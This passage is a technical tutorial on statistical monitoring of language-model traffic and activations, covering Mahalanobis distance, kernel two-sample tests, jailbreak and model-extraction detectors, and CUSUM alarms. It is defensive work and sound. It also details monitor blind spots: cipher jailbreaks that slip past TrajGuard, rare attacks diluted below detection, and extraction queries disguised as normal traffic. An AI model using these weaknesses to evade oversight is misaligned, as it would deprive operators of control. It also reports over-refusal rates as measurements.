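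The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses *λ* from the data, aiming to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the effect of a high *λ* with a score that combines six measurements and uses a covariance matrix estimated from 150 rows of data. In one comparison, Ledoit–Wolf chose *λ* = 0.79, and switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance changed the result only from −0.149 to −0.147.

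Operators should scale the coordinates before shrinking the covariance estimate. If 4,095 coordinates have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 10,000, the average variance is about 3.4. Shrinking halfway towards that average more than doubles the variance assigned to each of the 4,095 ordinary coordinates, which makes the score less sensitive to them.

Projecting activations onto fewer dimensions reduces the problem and can also make a concentrated signal easier to detect. Suppose an anomaly shifts activations by five standard deviations in one direction, which adds 25 to the squared distance. In 100 dimensions, this is 1.8 times the usual random variation in the squared distance. In 4,096 dimensions, it is less than 0.3 times. A probe aligned with that direction would register the full five standard deviations, which helps explain why probes do better on anomalies they were trained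 to detect.

The gain depends on keeping the principal components in which supported requests vary little. When Podolskiy and colleagues split the distance by component, unsupported requests differed from supported ones mainly after the 150th, so keeping only the top 150 would have removed most of the signal. This pattern appeared only after they trained RoBERTa on the supported request types, so it may not apply to general-purpose models.

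A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. This is risky when a few components dominate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two components can account for 50% to 90% of the variance. Qwen2.5-1.5B had activations of around 8,000, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. On unscaled activations from a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 90% rule might keep just two components and discard almost everything the operator wants to monitor.

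### Vectors of very different lengths

In many dimensions, a Gaussian distribution predicts that vectors from the same group will have nearly the same length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that many image models violate this prediction. In one model, the lengths varied far more than the fitted distribution implied, both between categories of image and within them. Images with longer vectors got higher scores whether or not they were unusual, so the monitor missed unusual images with short vectors, including some made of plain colour or simple noise.

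Suppose 5% of normal vectors deviate from the mean by twice as much as the rest in every direction. In 100 dimensions, the squared distance averages about 348 for these longer vectors and 87 for the rest. Almost all the longer vectors would cross the Gaussian threshold of 149, so the false positive rate would be about 5% instead of 0.1%. A threshold high enough to accept them would miss many real anomalies among the shorter vectors.

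Müller and Hein correct for this by dividing each vector by its length, both before estimating the mean and covariance and before scoring new vectors. They tested this on 44 image models, with thresholds that rejected 5% of normal images. The average share of unusual images that the monitor missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On the model with widely varying lengths, it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Three models did not improve, including two whose vector lengths were already close to the Gaussian prediction.

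These results come from image classifiers. With language models, the operator should scale or remove any coordinate that is far larger than the others before normalising. If one coordinate is 8,000 and the others are small, the vector's length is almost equal to that coordinate, and dividing by the length would spread its fluctuations to all the others. Normalisation also hides any problem that changes only the length, but recording the length separately preserves that information.

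### Several clusters in normal traffic

Mahalanobis distance assumes that activations from normal traffic form one cluster around a single mean. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) plotted activations from translation models and found several clusters instead.

Clusters distort the covariance as well as the mean. In the earlier example of two groups centred at −10 and +10, the pooled standard deviation is about 10. A request at +20 is ten within-group standard deviations from the nearest group but only two pooled standard deviations from the overall mean.

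Darrin and colleagues' detector uses the model's output probabilities instead of activations. It averages the next-token probabilities over the whole response and compares the result with the most similar average in the reference sample, so it needs no overall mean. For unfamiliar subject matter, such as medical text, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on unfamiliar languages, with 0.92 compared with 0.88. Because the two methods used different data, the comparison does not isolate the effect of clusters.

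An operator who wants to keep using activations can give each cluster its own mean and score a request by its distance to the nearest one:

*d*² = min over *c* of (*x* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*_c)

Podolskiy and colleagues used this version with their labelled request types. General traffic has no such labels, but the operator can group the vectors with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest mean and recomputes the means. The operator then estimates one shared covariance matrix from every vector's deviation from its own cluster's mean.

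Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each cluster would capture how the clusters differ in spread, but Chen and colleagues warn that these estimates become unstable as clusters get smaller. Dividing 206,000 requests into 100 equal clusters leaves 2,060 in each, which is too few to estimate an invertible 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix. A shared matrix avoids this problem but may cause too many false alarms in a cluster that varies more than the rest. Setting a separate threshold for each cluster can correct for the false alarms if the calibration sample has enough requests from each cluster.

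Chen and colleagues tested a clustered score based on sparse autoencoder features. It assigns each request to the nearest cluster, then adds up the absolute differences from that cluster's mean over the features most often active in safe traffic. The clustered score had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on five of six models. The gain was largest on GPT-oss-20B, at 0.900 against 0.843, and negligible on Qwen3-8B. The clustered score did worse on Gemma 4 26B, at 0.856 against 0.901. Both scores were well below the probe, which reached at least 0.972 on every model.

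### Variation common to all text

Some differences between activations come from features that vary in all text, such as length and style, and have little to do with the particular service. An ordinary request can score highly just because it is extreme in one of these features.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, addressed this with relative Mahalanobis distance. They fitted a second Gaussian distribution to a broad collection of text and subtracted its squared distance:

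relative score = *d*²(service) − *d*²(general text)

Suppose both distributions have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 on the first coordinate. On the second coordinate, the variance is 1 for the service's traffic and 100 for general text. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a squared distance of 9 from the service's traffic. The relative score of (3, 0) is 9 − 9 = 0, because general text varies just as much in that direction. The relative score of (0, 3) is 9 − 0.09 = 8.91, because that variation is common in general text but rare on the service.

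Ren and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarised BBC articles and on an English–French translation model. They averaged the activations over the input tokens and measured how well each score separated unfamiliar text from familiar text.

| Task | Unfamiliar text | AUROC, ordinary distance | AUROC, relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 |
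| Summarising | Articles from 38 other publications | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Summarising | Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Medical text | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| Translation | The Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 |
| Translation | Legal text | 0.511 | 0.389 |

The relative score helped most when the unfamiliar text resembled normal traffic, as with news from other publishers. Ordinary distance already detected the Reddit stories well. Both scores failed on legal text, where the relative score fell below chance. The legal text shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set, which may be why the model's activations looked familiar.

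The choice of general text affects what the relative score can detect. In the two-coordinate example, the point (6, 0) has a squared distance of 36 from the service's traffic but a relative score of 0. A jailbreak with a gibberish suffix could also lie far from both the service's traffic and the general text, and the subtraction would cancel much of the signal. Operators can keep both scores to avoid missing such cases. The relative score probably helps most on a specialised service, because a general chatbot's normal traffic already resembles general text.

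### Comparing a request with its neighbours

Local outlier factor (LOF) avoids means and covariance matrices altogether. It asks whether a request lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. The monitor finds the *k* nearest vectors in the reference sample and estimates the density around the request from how close they are. It then does the same for each neighbour and divides the neighbours' average density by the request's own density:

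LOF(*x*) = average density around the neighbours of *x* / density around *x*

An LOF near 1 means the request is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a much higher value suggests an outlier. If a request's nearest neighbours are about 1 unit away and their own nearest neighbours are about 0.1 units away, the LOF is about 10. If both distances are about 2 units, the LOF is about 1, even though this request is farther from its neighbours than the first one was. To prevent tiny gaps from producing enormous densities, the full method treats the distance to a neighbour as at least the distance from that neighbour to its own *k*-th nearest vector.

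LOF can therefore handle clusters of different shapes and densities, and it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. But if the reference sample contains thousands of near-identical requests built from one template, a harmless request with slightly different wording may get a very high score because its neighbours are so close together. Removing near-copies from the reference sample reduces this problem.

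The neighbours also depend on the distance used to find them. With Euclidean distance, a few coordinates with large variances can determine which vectors count as nearest. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* combines the two approaches by rescaling the whole space with one covariance matrix and then searching for the nearest neighbours there.

Direct comparisons give no clear reason to prefer neighbour-based scores. In Müller and Hein's tests on images, a monitor based on the distance to nearby vectors missed 48.9% of unusual images on average, while Mahalanobis distance on normalised vectors missed 34.9%. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, both LOF and Mahalanobis distance were mostly close to chance on one dataset. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that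 the best score for image classifiers depended on how the model arranged its activations and how unusual the test images were. Operators should therefore compare several scores on the model they deploy.

### Tracking the distance during a response

TrajGuard, the monitor that Liu and colleagues built to stop jailbreaks, computes Mahalanobis distances while the model is responding. At each of eight layers, it averages the vectors of the last three tokens and projects the result onto 64 principal components. It then measures the distance to two reference distributions, one fitted to 8,000 harmless instructions and the other to 10,000 malicious ones:

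risk = *d*(harmless) − *d*(malicious)

The risk rises as the response moves away from the harmless instructions and towards the malicious ones. This resembles Ren and colleagues' relative score, but with malicious instructions instead of general text.

At each layer, the monitor smooths scores over eight tokens using a trimmed average, which ignores the most extreme readings. It then averages across layers and combines the result with the previous running score, giving the new value a weight of 20%. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores from harmless responses. After three scores in a row above this threshold, the system pauses the response and prompts the model itself to classify the text so far as safe or unsafe. If the model classifies it as unsafe, the system stops the response. Otherwise, the system resets the running score to zero and the response continues.

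Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models, using 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without TrajGuard | Attacks that succeeded with TrajGuard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% | 87% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% | 93% |

The paper reports an average detection rate of 95%, but this figure is the share of attacks that failed with TrajGuard running. It includes attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, so it is not a true positive rate. The monitor was weakest against requests written in a cipher. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the success rate of those attacks only from 20% to 14%.

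The low false-alarm rate depends heavily on the final check by the model. On Vicuna-7B, the full system stopped none of 200 ordinary instructions. The model alone wrongly refused 37% of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, and the full system raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points. Without the final check, the false-positive rate on harmless requests rose by 18.4 points. The distance score triggered a check on about 6% of the ordinary instructions and 47% of the questions that sound dangerous.

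These rates are far above the 0.5% that Liu and colleagues aimed for when they set the threshold. One likely reason is that a long response gives the score many chances to cross the threshold. Another is that questions about dangerous-sounding topics may produce activations close to those of malicious instructions.

The number of consecutive high readings required to trigger a check also makes a large difference. When one reading was enough, attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 2% of the time, but wrongful refusals rose by 8.9 points instead of 1.5. Requiring five readings lowered the increase to 0.8 points but raised the attack success rate from 5% to 10%.

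## Comparing batches of traffic with kernel two-sample tests

Scoring requests one at a time can miss a population shift, such as the one on Copilot at weekends. To detect such a shift, the operator can use a two-sample test, which checks whether the window and the reference sample could have come from the same distribution.

The simplest version compares the two means, but samples with the same mean can still differ. If normal requests form two equal groups at −10 and +10 on one coordinate, and every request in the window lies near 0, both means are near 0. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. These tests can also detect differences in spread, shape and clustering.

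### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*σ*²)

Here ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the Euclidean distance between the vectors, and *σ* is the kernel width. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 for vectors one width apart, and about 0.01 for vectors three widths apart.

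Let *P* be the distribution of the reference traffic and *Q* the distribution of the window's traffic. The squared MMD is

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

E means the average, *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from *P*, and *y* and *y*′ are independent draws from *Q*. The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the third uses the average similarity between a draw from *P* and a draw from *Q*. If *P* and *Q* are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the distributions are the same.

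The operator has only samples, so the MMD must be estimated. With *m* reference vectors and *n* window vectors, the unbiased estimate is

MMD²ᵤ = Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) / *m*(*m* − 1) + Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / *n*(*n* − 1) − 2 Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / *mn*

The first two sums leave out pairs with *i* = *j*, because every vector has a similarity of 1 to itself. The estimate is correct on average, so it is sometimes negative when the true value is zero.

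Suppose the reference sample is 0, 1, 2, the window is 4, 5, 6, and the kernel width is 1. The similarity is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2, 0.01 at distance 3, and almost zero beyond that. Within each sample, the average similarity is (0.61 + 0.61 + 0.14) / 3 = 0.45. Of the nine pairs across the two samples, one is at distance 2 and two are at distance 3, so their average similarity is about 0.02. The estimate is therefore 0.45 + 0.45 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.86.

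### The permutation test

To judge whether 0.86 is large, the operator needs to know what values chance alone would produce. A permutation test estimates this from the data:

1. Compute MMD² for the reference sample and the window.
2. Pool all the vectors and ignore which sample each came from.
3. Divide the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute MMD² again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.
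5. Count the random divisions that give a value at least as large as the original. Add 1 to this count and to the number of divisions, then divide the first by the second. The result is the *p*-value.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the original division is one of many equally likely divisions, so it should rarely give an extreme value. Raising an alarm when the *p*-value is at most 0.05 gives a false-positive rate of at most 5% for a single test. An operator who tests every hour at that level could still expect about one false alarm a day.

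With six vectors, the operator can try every division instead of sampling them. There are 20 ways to assign three vectors to the reference sample and three to the window. Assigning 0, 1, 4 to the reference sample and 2, 5, 6 to the window gives an MMD² of 0.05. The largest value is 0.86, which occurs only for the original division and the same division with the samples swapped. The next largest is 0.12. The *p*-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10. With so few vectors, the *p*-value can't be as low as 0.05 even when the samples are completely separate.

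*Drift detection on Amazon reviews*, a tutorial for the software library Alibi Detect, applies the test to activations from the language model BERT. It compares 1,000 reference reviews with windows of 1,000 reviews, using 1,000 permutations. The *p*-values were 0.205 and 0.898 for two windows from the same source as the reference, and rounded to 0.000 for two windows containing only four-star reviews. The four-star reviews also came from a different part of the dataset, so their ratings may not fully explain the difference.

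The test assumes that requests are independent, but in live traffic they often aren't. If one customer sends 200 near-identical requests, shuffling spreads them across both groups and makes chance differences look smaller than they are. Operators can shuffle whole accounts or conversations instead of individual requests. They can also set the threshold using MMD values from many pairs of past normal windows, which accounts for ordinary variation between hours and days.

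### Choosing the kernel width

The width determines which differences the test can detect. If it is much larger than the distances in the data, the squared MMD is approximately

MMD² ≈ ‖*μ*_P − *μ*_Q‖² / *σ*²

where *μ*_P and *μ*_Q are the two means. A test with a very wide kernel therefore compares little more than the means, and would probably miss the example in which two groups merged into one at their midpoint.

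If the kernel is too narrow, almost all pairs have a similarity near zero. Suppose vectors have 256 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. Two such vectors are typically about 22.6 units apart, and a kernel with a width of 1 gives them a similarity of about 10⁻¹¹¹. The estimate then depends almost entirely on near-copies, so the test would miss a broad shift in topic or style.

Gretton and colleagues set the width to the median distance between vectors in the pooled sample, so a pair at that distance has a similarity of 0.61. They describe this as a compromise, and the best choice was still an open research question. The median can be much too wide for detecting a problem whose vectors form a small, tight cluster. It can also mislead if a few coordinates dominate the distances, so the operator should scale the coordinates first, as with Mahalanobis distance.

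Operators can test several widths, but choosing the one with the smallest *p*-value makes false alarms more likely. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest. Operators can also combine the results from all widths into one statistic and recompute it for every permutation. Choosing the width with the largest MMD is also unsound. As *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) explains, multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant, so values from different kernels aren't comparable.

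### The dilution law

Most windows that contain a problem also contain many normal requests. Suppose a share *ε* of the window comes from a problem distribution *R*, and the rest comes from the reference distribution *P*. Let *k*_PP be the average similarity between two normal requests, *k*_RR the average between two problem requests, and *k*_PR the average between one of each. Then

E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] = (1 − *ε*)² *k*_PP + 2*ε*(1 − *ε*) *k*_PR + *ε*² *k*_RR

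E[*k*(*x*, *y*)] = (1 − *ε*) *k*_PP + *ε* *k*_PR

Substituting these into the formula for MMD² and collecting terms gives

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = *ε*² (*k*_PP + *k*_RR − 2*k*_PR) = *ε*² MMD²(*P*, *R*)

The MMD is therefore proportional to the problem's share of the window, and MMD² to the square of that share. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% reduces MMD² by a factor of 100.

When two samples of size *n* come from the same distribution, chance variation in the estimated MMD² is proportional to 1/*n*. To detect a problem, *ε*² must be large compared with 1/*n*, so the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/*ε*². If 500 requests are enough to detect a problem that makes up 10% of the window, the law gives these sizes for smaller shares:

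| Problem's share of the window | Requests needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 500 |
| 5% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,000,000 |

The reference sample has to grow too, because it adds its own chance variation. The retailer has 5,000 reference requests for German emails. Even with an unlimited window, a test against a reference sample of that size is only as sensitive as one comparing two samples of 10,000. In this example, the smallest detectable share would be about 2.2%.

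Large samples also take more computation, because the standard estimate compares every pair of vectors. Two samples of 50,000 contain about 5 billion pairs. In *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025) convert each vector into a list of sines and cosines with random frequencies. The MMD is then approximately the distance between the two samples' average lists, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of requests.

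A larger window helps only if the problem continues at the same rate. The signal relative to chance variation depends on *ε*√*n*, which equals the number of problem requests divided by √*n*. A burst of 50 problem requests gives 2.2 in a window of 500 requests but only 0.22 in a window of 50,000.

Grouping traffic by account can therefore help more than collecting more of it. Suppose an attacker's account sends 100 of the 100,000 requests in an hour. *ε*√*n* is about 0.3 for the whole hour, but 10 for a window of only that account's requests. The threshold must then come from windows of individual normal accounts, because one person's requests rarely resemble a random sample of all traffic.

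### Detecting model extraction

In a model extraction attack, someone sends a service many queries and uses the answers to train a copy of its model. Each query may look ordinary, so a two-sample test, which compares whole batches, is a natural way to detect the attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests an MMD detector on 14 combinations of attack queries and normal queries. The detector uses text embeddings, which are vectors that a small, separate model produces to represent the meaning of each query. It doesn't use the served model's activations, so it can detect changes in what users send but not changes in the model itself.

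The detector compares each window with 20 random batches of normal queries and averages the MMD² estimates. Its kernel averages four Gaussian kernels with widths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the median distance. Liu, Guo and Dong set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the estimates from 1,000 pairs of normal batches.

With windows of 1,500 queries, the detector raised alarms on 0.3% of attack-free windows, far below the 5% implied by the threshold. One likely reason is that each score averages 20 comparisons, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. The detector flagged every window in which attack queries made up at least 25% of the traffic, 93.7% of those with a 10% share, and 59.0% of those with a 5% share.

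A separate test on five of the combinations shows how window size and attack share work together:

| Queries in window | Attack share | *ε*√*n* | Windows caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1.0 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 1.9 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 3.9 | 93.6% |

The detection rate rises with *ε*√*n*, as the dilution law predicts. An operator would need about 37,500 queries per window to detect a 1% share as reliably as the 5% share in the third row.

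Liu, Guo and Dong also added attack queries to the reference data and recalculated the threshold. The table shows how often the detector then raised an alarm.

| Attack share in reference | Attack-free windows | Windows with 5% attacks | Windows with 10% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

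The dilution law explains this pattern. If attacks make up a share *a* of the reference and a share *b* of the window, the MMD is proportional to the difference between *a* and *b*. Whenever the shares differ by five percentage points, the alarm rate is about 60%, even when the reference contains the attacks and the window is clean. When the shares are equal, the detector almost never raises an alarm.

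Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings caught more of the windows with a 5% attack share (70.5% compared with 59.0%), but it also raised alarms on 14.2% of attack-free windows. Because the false-positive rates differ so much, these figures don't show which score better separates windows with attacks from those without.

Attackers can also choose queries that resemble normal traffic. On a sentiment-classification task, one such strategy reduced the detection rate from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up 5% of traffic. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. The strategy also lowered the stolen copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%.

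The normal windows were random samples from fixed collections such as film reviews and medical questions, so they didn't change from hour to hour the way live traffic does. An operator should therefore expect a false alarm rate above 0.3%.

### Why harmless differences become significant

With enough data, a two-sample test will detect almost any real difference, however unimportant. Suppose the mean of one coordinate shifts by 0.02 standard deviations because slightly more customers ask about refunds. That shift is about 0.6 standard errors in a window of 1,000 requests, well within chance variation, but 20 standard errors in a window of a million.

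By the dilution law, if German rises from 40% to 41% of traffic and English falls from 60% to 59%, the MMD equals 1% of the MMD between German and English requests. An attack that makes up 1% of the window produces the same MMD if it differs from normal traffic as much as German differs from English. If the window is large enough for the test to detect the attack, the test will also detect the harmless change in languages.

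Activations do reflect such harmless differences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a test of two probes meant to detect harmful prompts. The early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.643. The middle-layer probe detected harm much better, with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also distinguished the harmless collections, with an AUROC of 0.792.

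A *p*-value indicates how surprising a difference would be if the distributions were the same, but not how large the difference is. The operator should therefore also report an effect size, such as the estimated MMD², along with its uncertainty. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland and Deka, 2019) gives formulas for estimating that uncertainty.

The operator can interpret the effect size by comparing it with past values computed with the same kernel. Suppose MMD² between consecutive normal weeks is sometimes as high as 0.0006. If this week's value is 0.0004 with a *p*-value of 0.001, the difference is probably real but within the normal range.

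The operator can also build a tolerance into the test. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests of whether two distributions are close enough to treat as equivalent, rather than whether they are identical. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) instead compares the outlier scores in the two samples and detects a change only if the new sample is substantially worse than the reference.

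However, a tolerance can hide serious but rare problems, because they also have small effect sizes. If the operator ignores every difference smaller than the one produced by a one-percentage-point change in the language mix, some attacks that make up 1% of traffic will go undetected. Using a separate reference for each language removes this source of variation and allows a smaller tolerance. If the separate references would be too small, the operator can weight a shared reference to match the window's language mix.

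### Finding the requests behind a difference

A significant result applies to the window as a whole and doesn't identify the unusual requests. The witness function helps find them. For any vector *t*, it is the average similarity to the window minus the average similarity to the reference sample:

*w*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*y*ⱼ, *t*) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *t*)

The witness function is positive where the window has proportionally more requests than the reference sample, and negative where it has fewer. In the example with 0, 1, 2 as the reference and 4, 5, 6 as the window, it is 0.53 at 4, 0.73 at 5 and 0.58 at 6. The value is highest at 5 because that point has close neighbours on both sides.

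Reviewers can rank the window's requests by this value and read the highest first. They can also check reference requests with strongly negative values to see what has become less common. For example, if a software fault stops photographs from reaching the model, scoring requests one at a time can't detect the missing ones, but the witness function would be negative in the region they used to occupy.

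Normal requests near an attack cluster also get high values, as do harmless requests built from a suddenly popular template, so a high value doesn't mean that a particular request is a problem. The ranking also depends on the kernel width, since a wide kernel can blur a small cluster into the traffic around it.

### Adaptive tests on activations

Chance variation across all normal traffic can hide a small cluster of problems. An adaptive test reduces this noise by learning where the window and the reference differ most. Suppose one region of the activation space contains 0.1% of normal requests and half of all problem requests. If 1% of a 1,000-request window are problems, the region would contain, on average, about one normal request and five problem requests. Those five extra requests are about five standard deviations of the normal count.

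It is hard to find the region without knowing the problem in advance. A search over many regions will always find some that are crowded by chance, so the operator must repeat the whole search on normal windows to learn how large an excess can arise by chance.

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) compare a window of data with a reference sample using SparKer, a method described in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*. SparKer places a few Gaussian kernels, usually five, among the data and trains their positions and heights to model how much more common each kind of case is in the window than in the reference. The kernels start wide, so they can respond to distant differences, and gradually narrow around the largest ones. Grosso and colleagues set the threshold by running the method on 300 anomaly-free samples.

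One test of SparKer used the 1,000 output values of an image classifier. When 1% of the images were striped textures that the classifier hadn't been trained on, SparKer detected the difference in 46% of trials at a false-positive rate of 5%. The other methods designed to find unfamiliar data detected it in fewer than 20% of trials.

Another test of SparKer used samples of 1,000 lines that mixed real lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* with AI-generated imitations, each represented by a text embedding. When 5% of the lines were imitations, SparKer detected nearly every contaminated sample, at least five times as many as any other method tested. The highest-scoring lines repeated certain openings, including one that never occurs in the poem. These results come from images and text embeddings, so they don't establish how well SparKer would work on a language model's activations.

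*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies an adaptive test to a language model's activations. The paper addresses iterative jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps revising a prompt until one version gets past the defences. Checks on single prompts can miss these attempts, but many related attempts may change the distribution of a batch. The test needs only attack-free traffic as its reference. It scores the batch and identifies the directions in activation space where the attack signal appears.

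On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also revealed two groups of jailbreaks, one of direct requests and one of scaffolded prompts, which wrap the request in additional text. The two groups differ from normal traffic in nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear probe aligned with one group's direction would barely respond to the other group. This finding contradicts the idea that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request.

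The same two directions appear in harmless prompts, so they may partly reflect how a prompt is constructed rather than whether it is harmful. If so, an increase in harmless prompts that are long and structured could also trigger the test.

### Using a classifier as the test

Another way to compare two samples is to train a classifier to tell them apart. The operator labels the reference requests 0 and the window requests 1, trains the classifier on part of the data, and measures its AUROC on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the AUROC should be close to 0.5.

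Alibi Detect's tutorial also runs this test on the Amazon reviews, with a classifier built on a different language model. In the first set of runs, the *p*-values were 0.644 and 0.697 for windows from the same source as the reference, and 0.006 and 0.003 for four-star reviews. The classifier therefore led to the same conclusions as MMD.

A classifier can learn which combinations of coordinates matter, whereas a standard MMD test relies on the distances the operator has chosen. However, the classifier uses part of the data for training. Grosso and colleagues note that classifier tests work well when anomalies are common but lose sensitivity when they are rare.

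hamel.dev's *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, a practical guide, treats an AUROC of at least 0.60 as evidence of drift. This cutoff is too high for rare problems. If a share *ε* of the window consists of problem requests that a classifier can recognise perfectly, and the rest is indistinguishable from the reference, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + *ε*/2. A problem that makes up 10% of the window gives at most 0.55, and reaching 0.60 would take a share of 20%. A permutation test can detect much smaller departures from 0.5 if there are enough requests. The guide also warns that failing to find drift doesn't prove there is none, since another classifier or other features might reveal it.

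## Monitoring a continuous stream

A two-sample test compares one window with the reference sample, but a deployed monitor repeats the comparison every hour or day. Even if the distribution never changes, a daily test at the 5% level gives on average 365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms a year, and an hourly test at the 1% level gives 8,760 × 0.01 ≈ 88.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), an ordinary statistical bound kept false alarms at the chosen level when the researchers checked it once, at a time fixed in advance, but not when they checked it continuously. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks brings false alarms back under control, but it makes real changes harder to detect.

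### Average run length and detection delay

Average run length and detection delay are more useful than the false-positive rate per test for a monitor that runs continuously. The average run length is the expected time between false alarms when nothing has changed. A daily test at the 5% level has an average run length of 1/0.05 = 20 days if the days are independent. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm.

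Improving one of these measures worsens the other. Suppose the operator computes one drift score a day and standardises it so that on normal days it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A problem then raises the mean to 1 and keeps it there.

| Alarm when the day's score exceeds | Average run length | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 days | 6 days |
| 3 | 741 days | 44 days |

No monitor can escape this trade-off, but a good one pays much less for a long run length. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses a classical lower bound on the delay:

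delay ≥ ln(average run length) / *D*, approximately, for long run lengths

*D* is the average evidence for the change that each new observation provides. For a shift of one standard deviation in a normal distribution, *D* is 0.5. Making the run length ten times longer should therefore add about 2.3/0.5 = 4.6 days to the best possible monitor's detection delay. In the table, a run length 17 times longer adds 38 days, because the one-day threshold is applied only to the current day's data.

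### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from day to day:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *z*(*t*) is the day's standardised drift score, which might come from the MMD for the day's window or the average Mahalanobis distance of its requests. The monitor raises an alarm when *S*(*t*) exceeds *h*. On normal days *z*(*t*) averages zero, so subtracting the constant *k* tends to lower the sum. The floor at zero keeps a long run of normal days from building up a negative total that would hide a later change.

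In this invented example, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5, the sum starts at zero, and a lasting shift of one standard deviation begins on day 1. The shift adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day to the sum on average, so the sum takes about ten days to reach 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z*(*t*) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
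| *S*(*t*) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

No single day looks alarming, and a one-day threshold of 2 would have missed the whole episode.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a formula for the average run length:

average run length ≈ (exp(2*kb*) − 2*kb* − 1) / 2*k*², where *b* = *h* + 1.166

For *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the formula gives an average of about 940 days between false alarms. Replacing *k* with *k* minus the size of the shift gives the average detection delay, which is 10.3 days for a shift of one standard deviation. A one-day threshold with the same false alarm rate would be 3.07 standard deviations, and it would take an average of 52 days to detect the same shift. The one-day threshold is faster for a sudden shift of four standard deviations, usually reacting on the same day, while the cumulative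 sum takes about two days. Bourazas notes that operators often run both.

With an average run length of 940 days, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is about 32%, because false alarms arrive almost at random.

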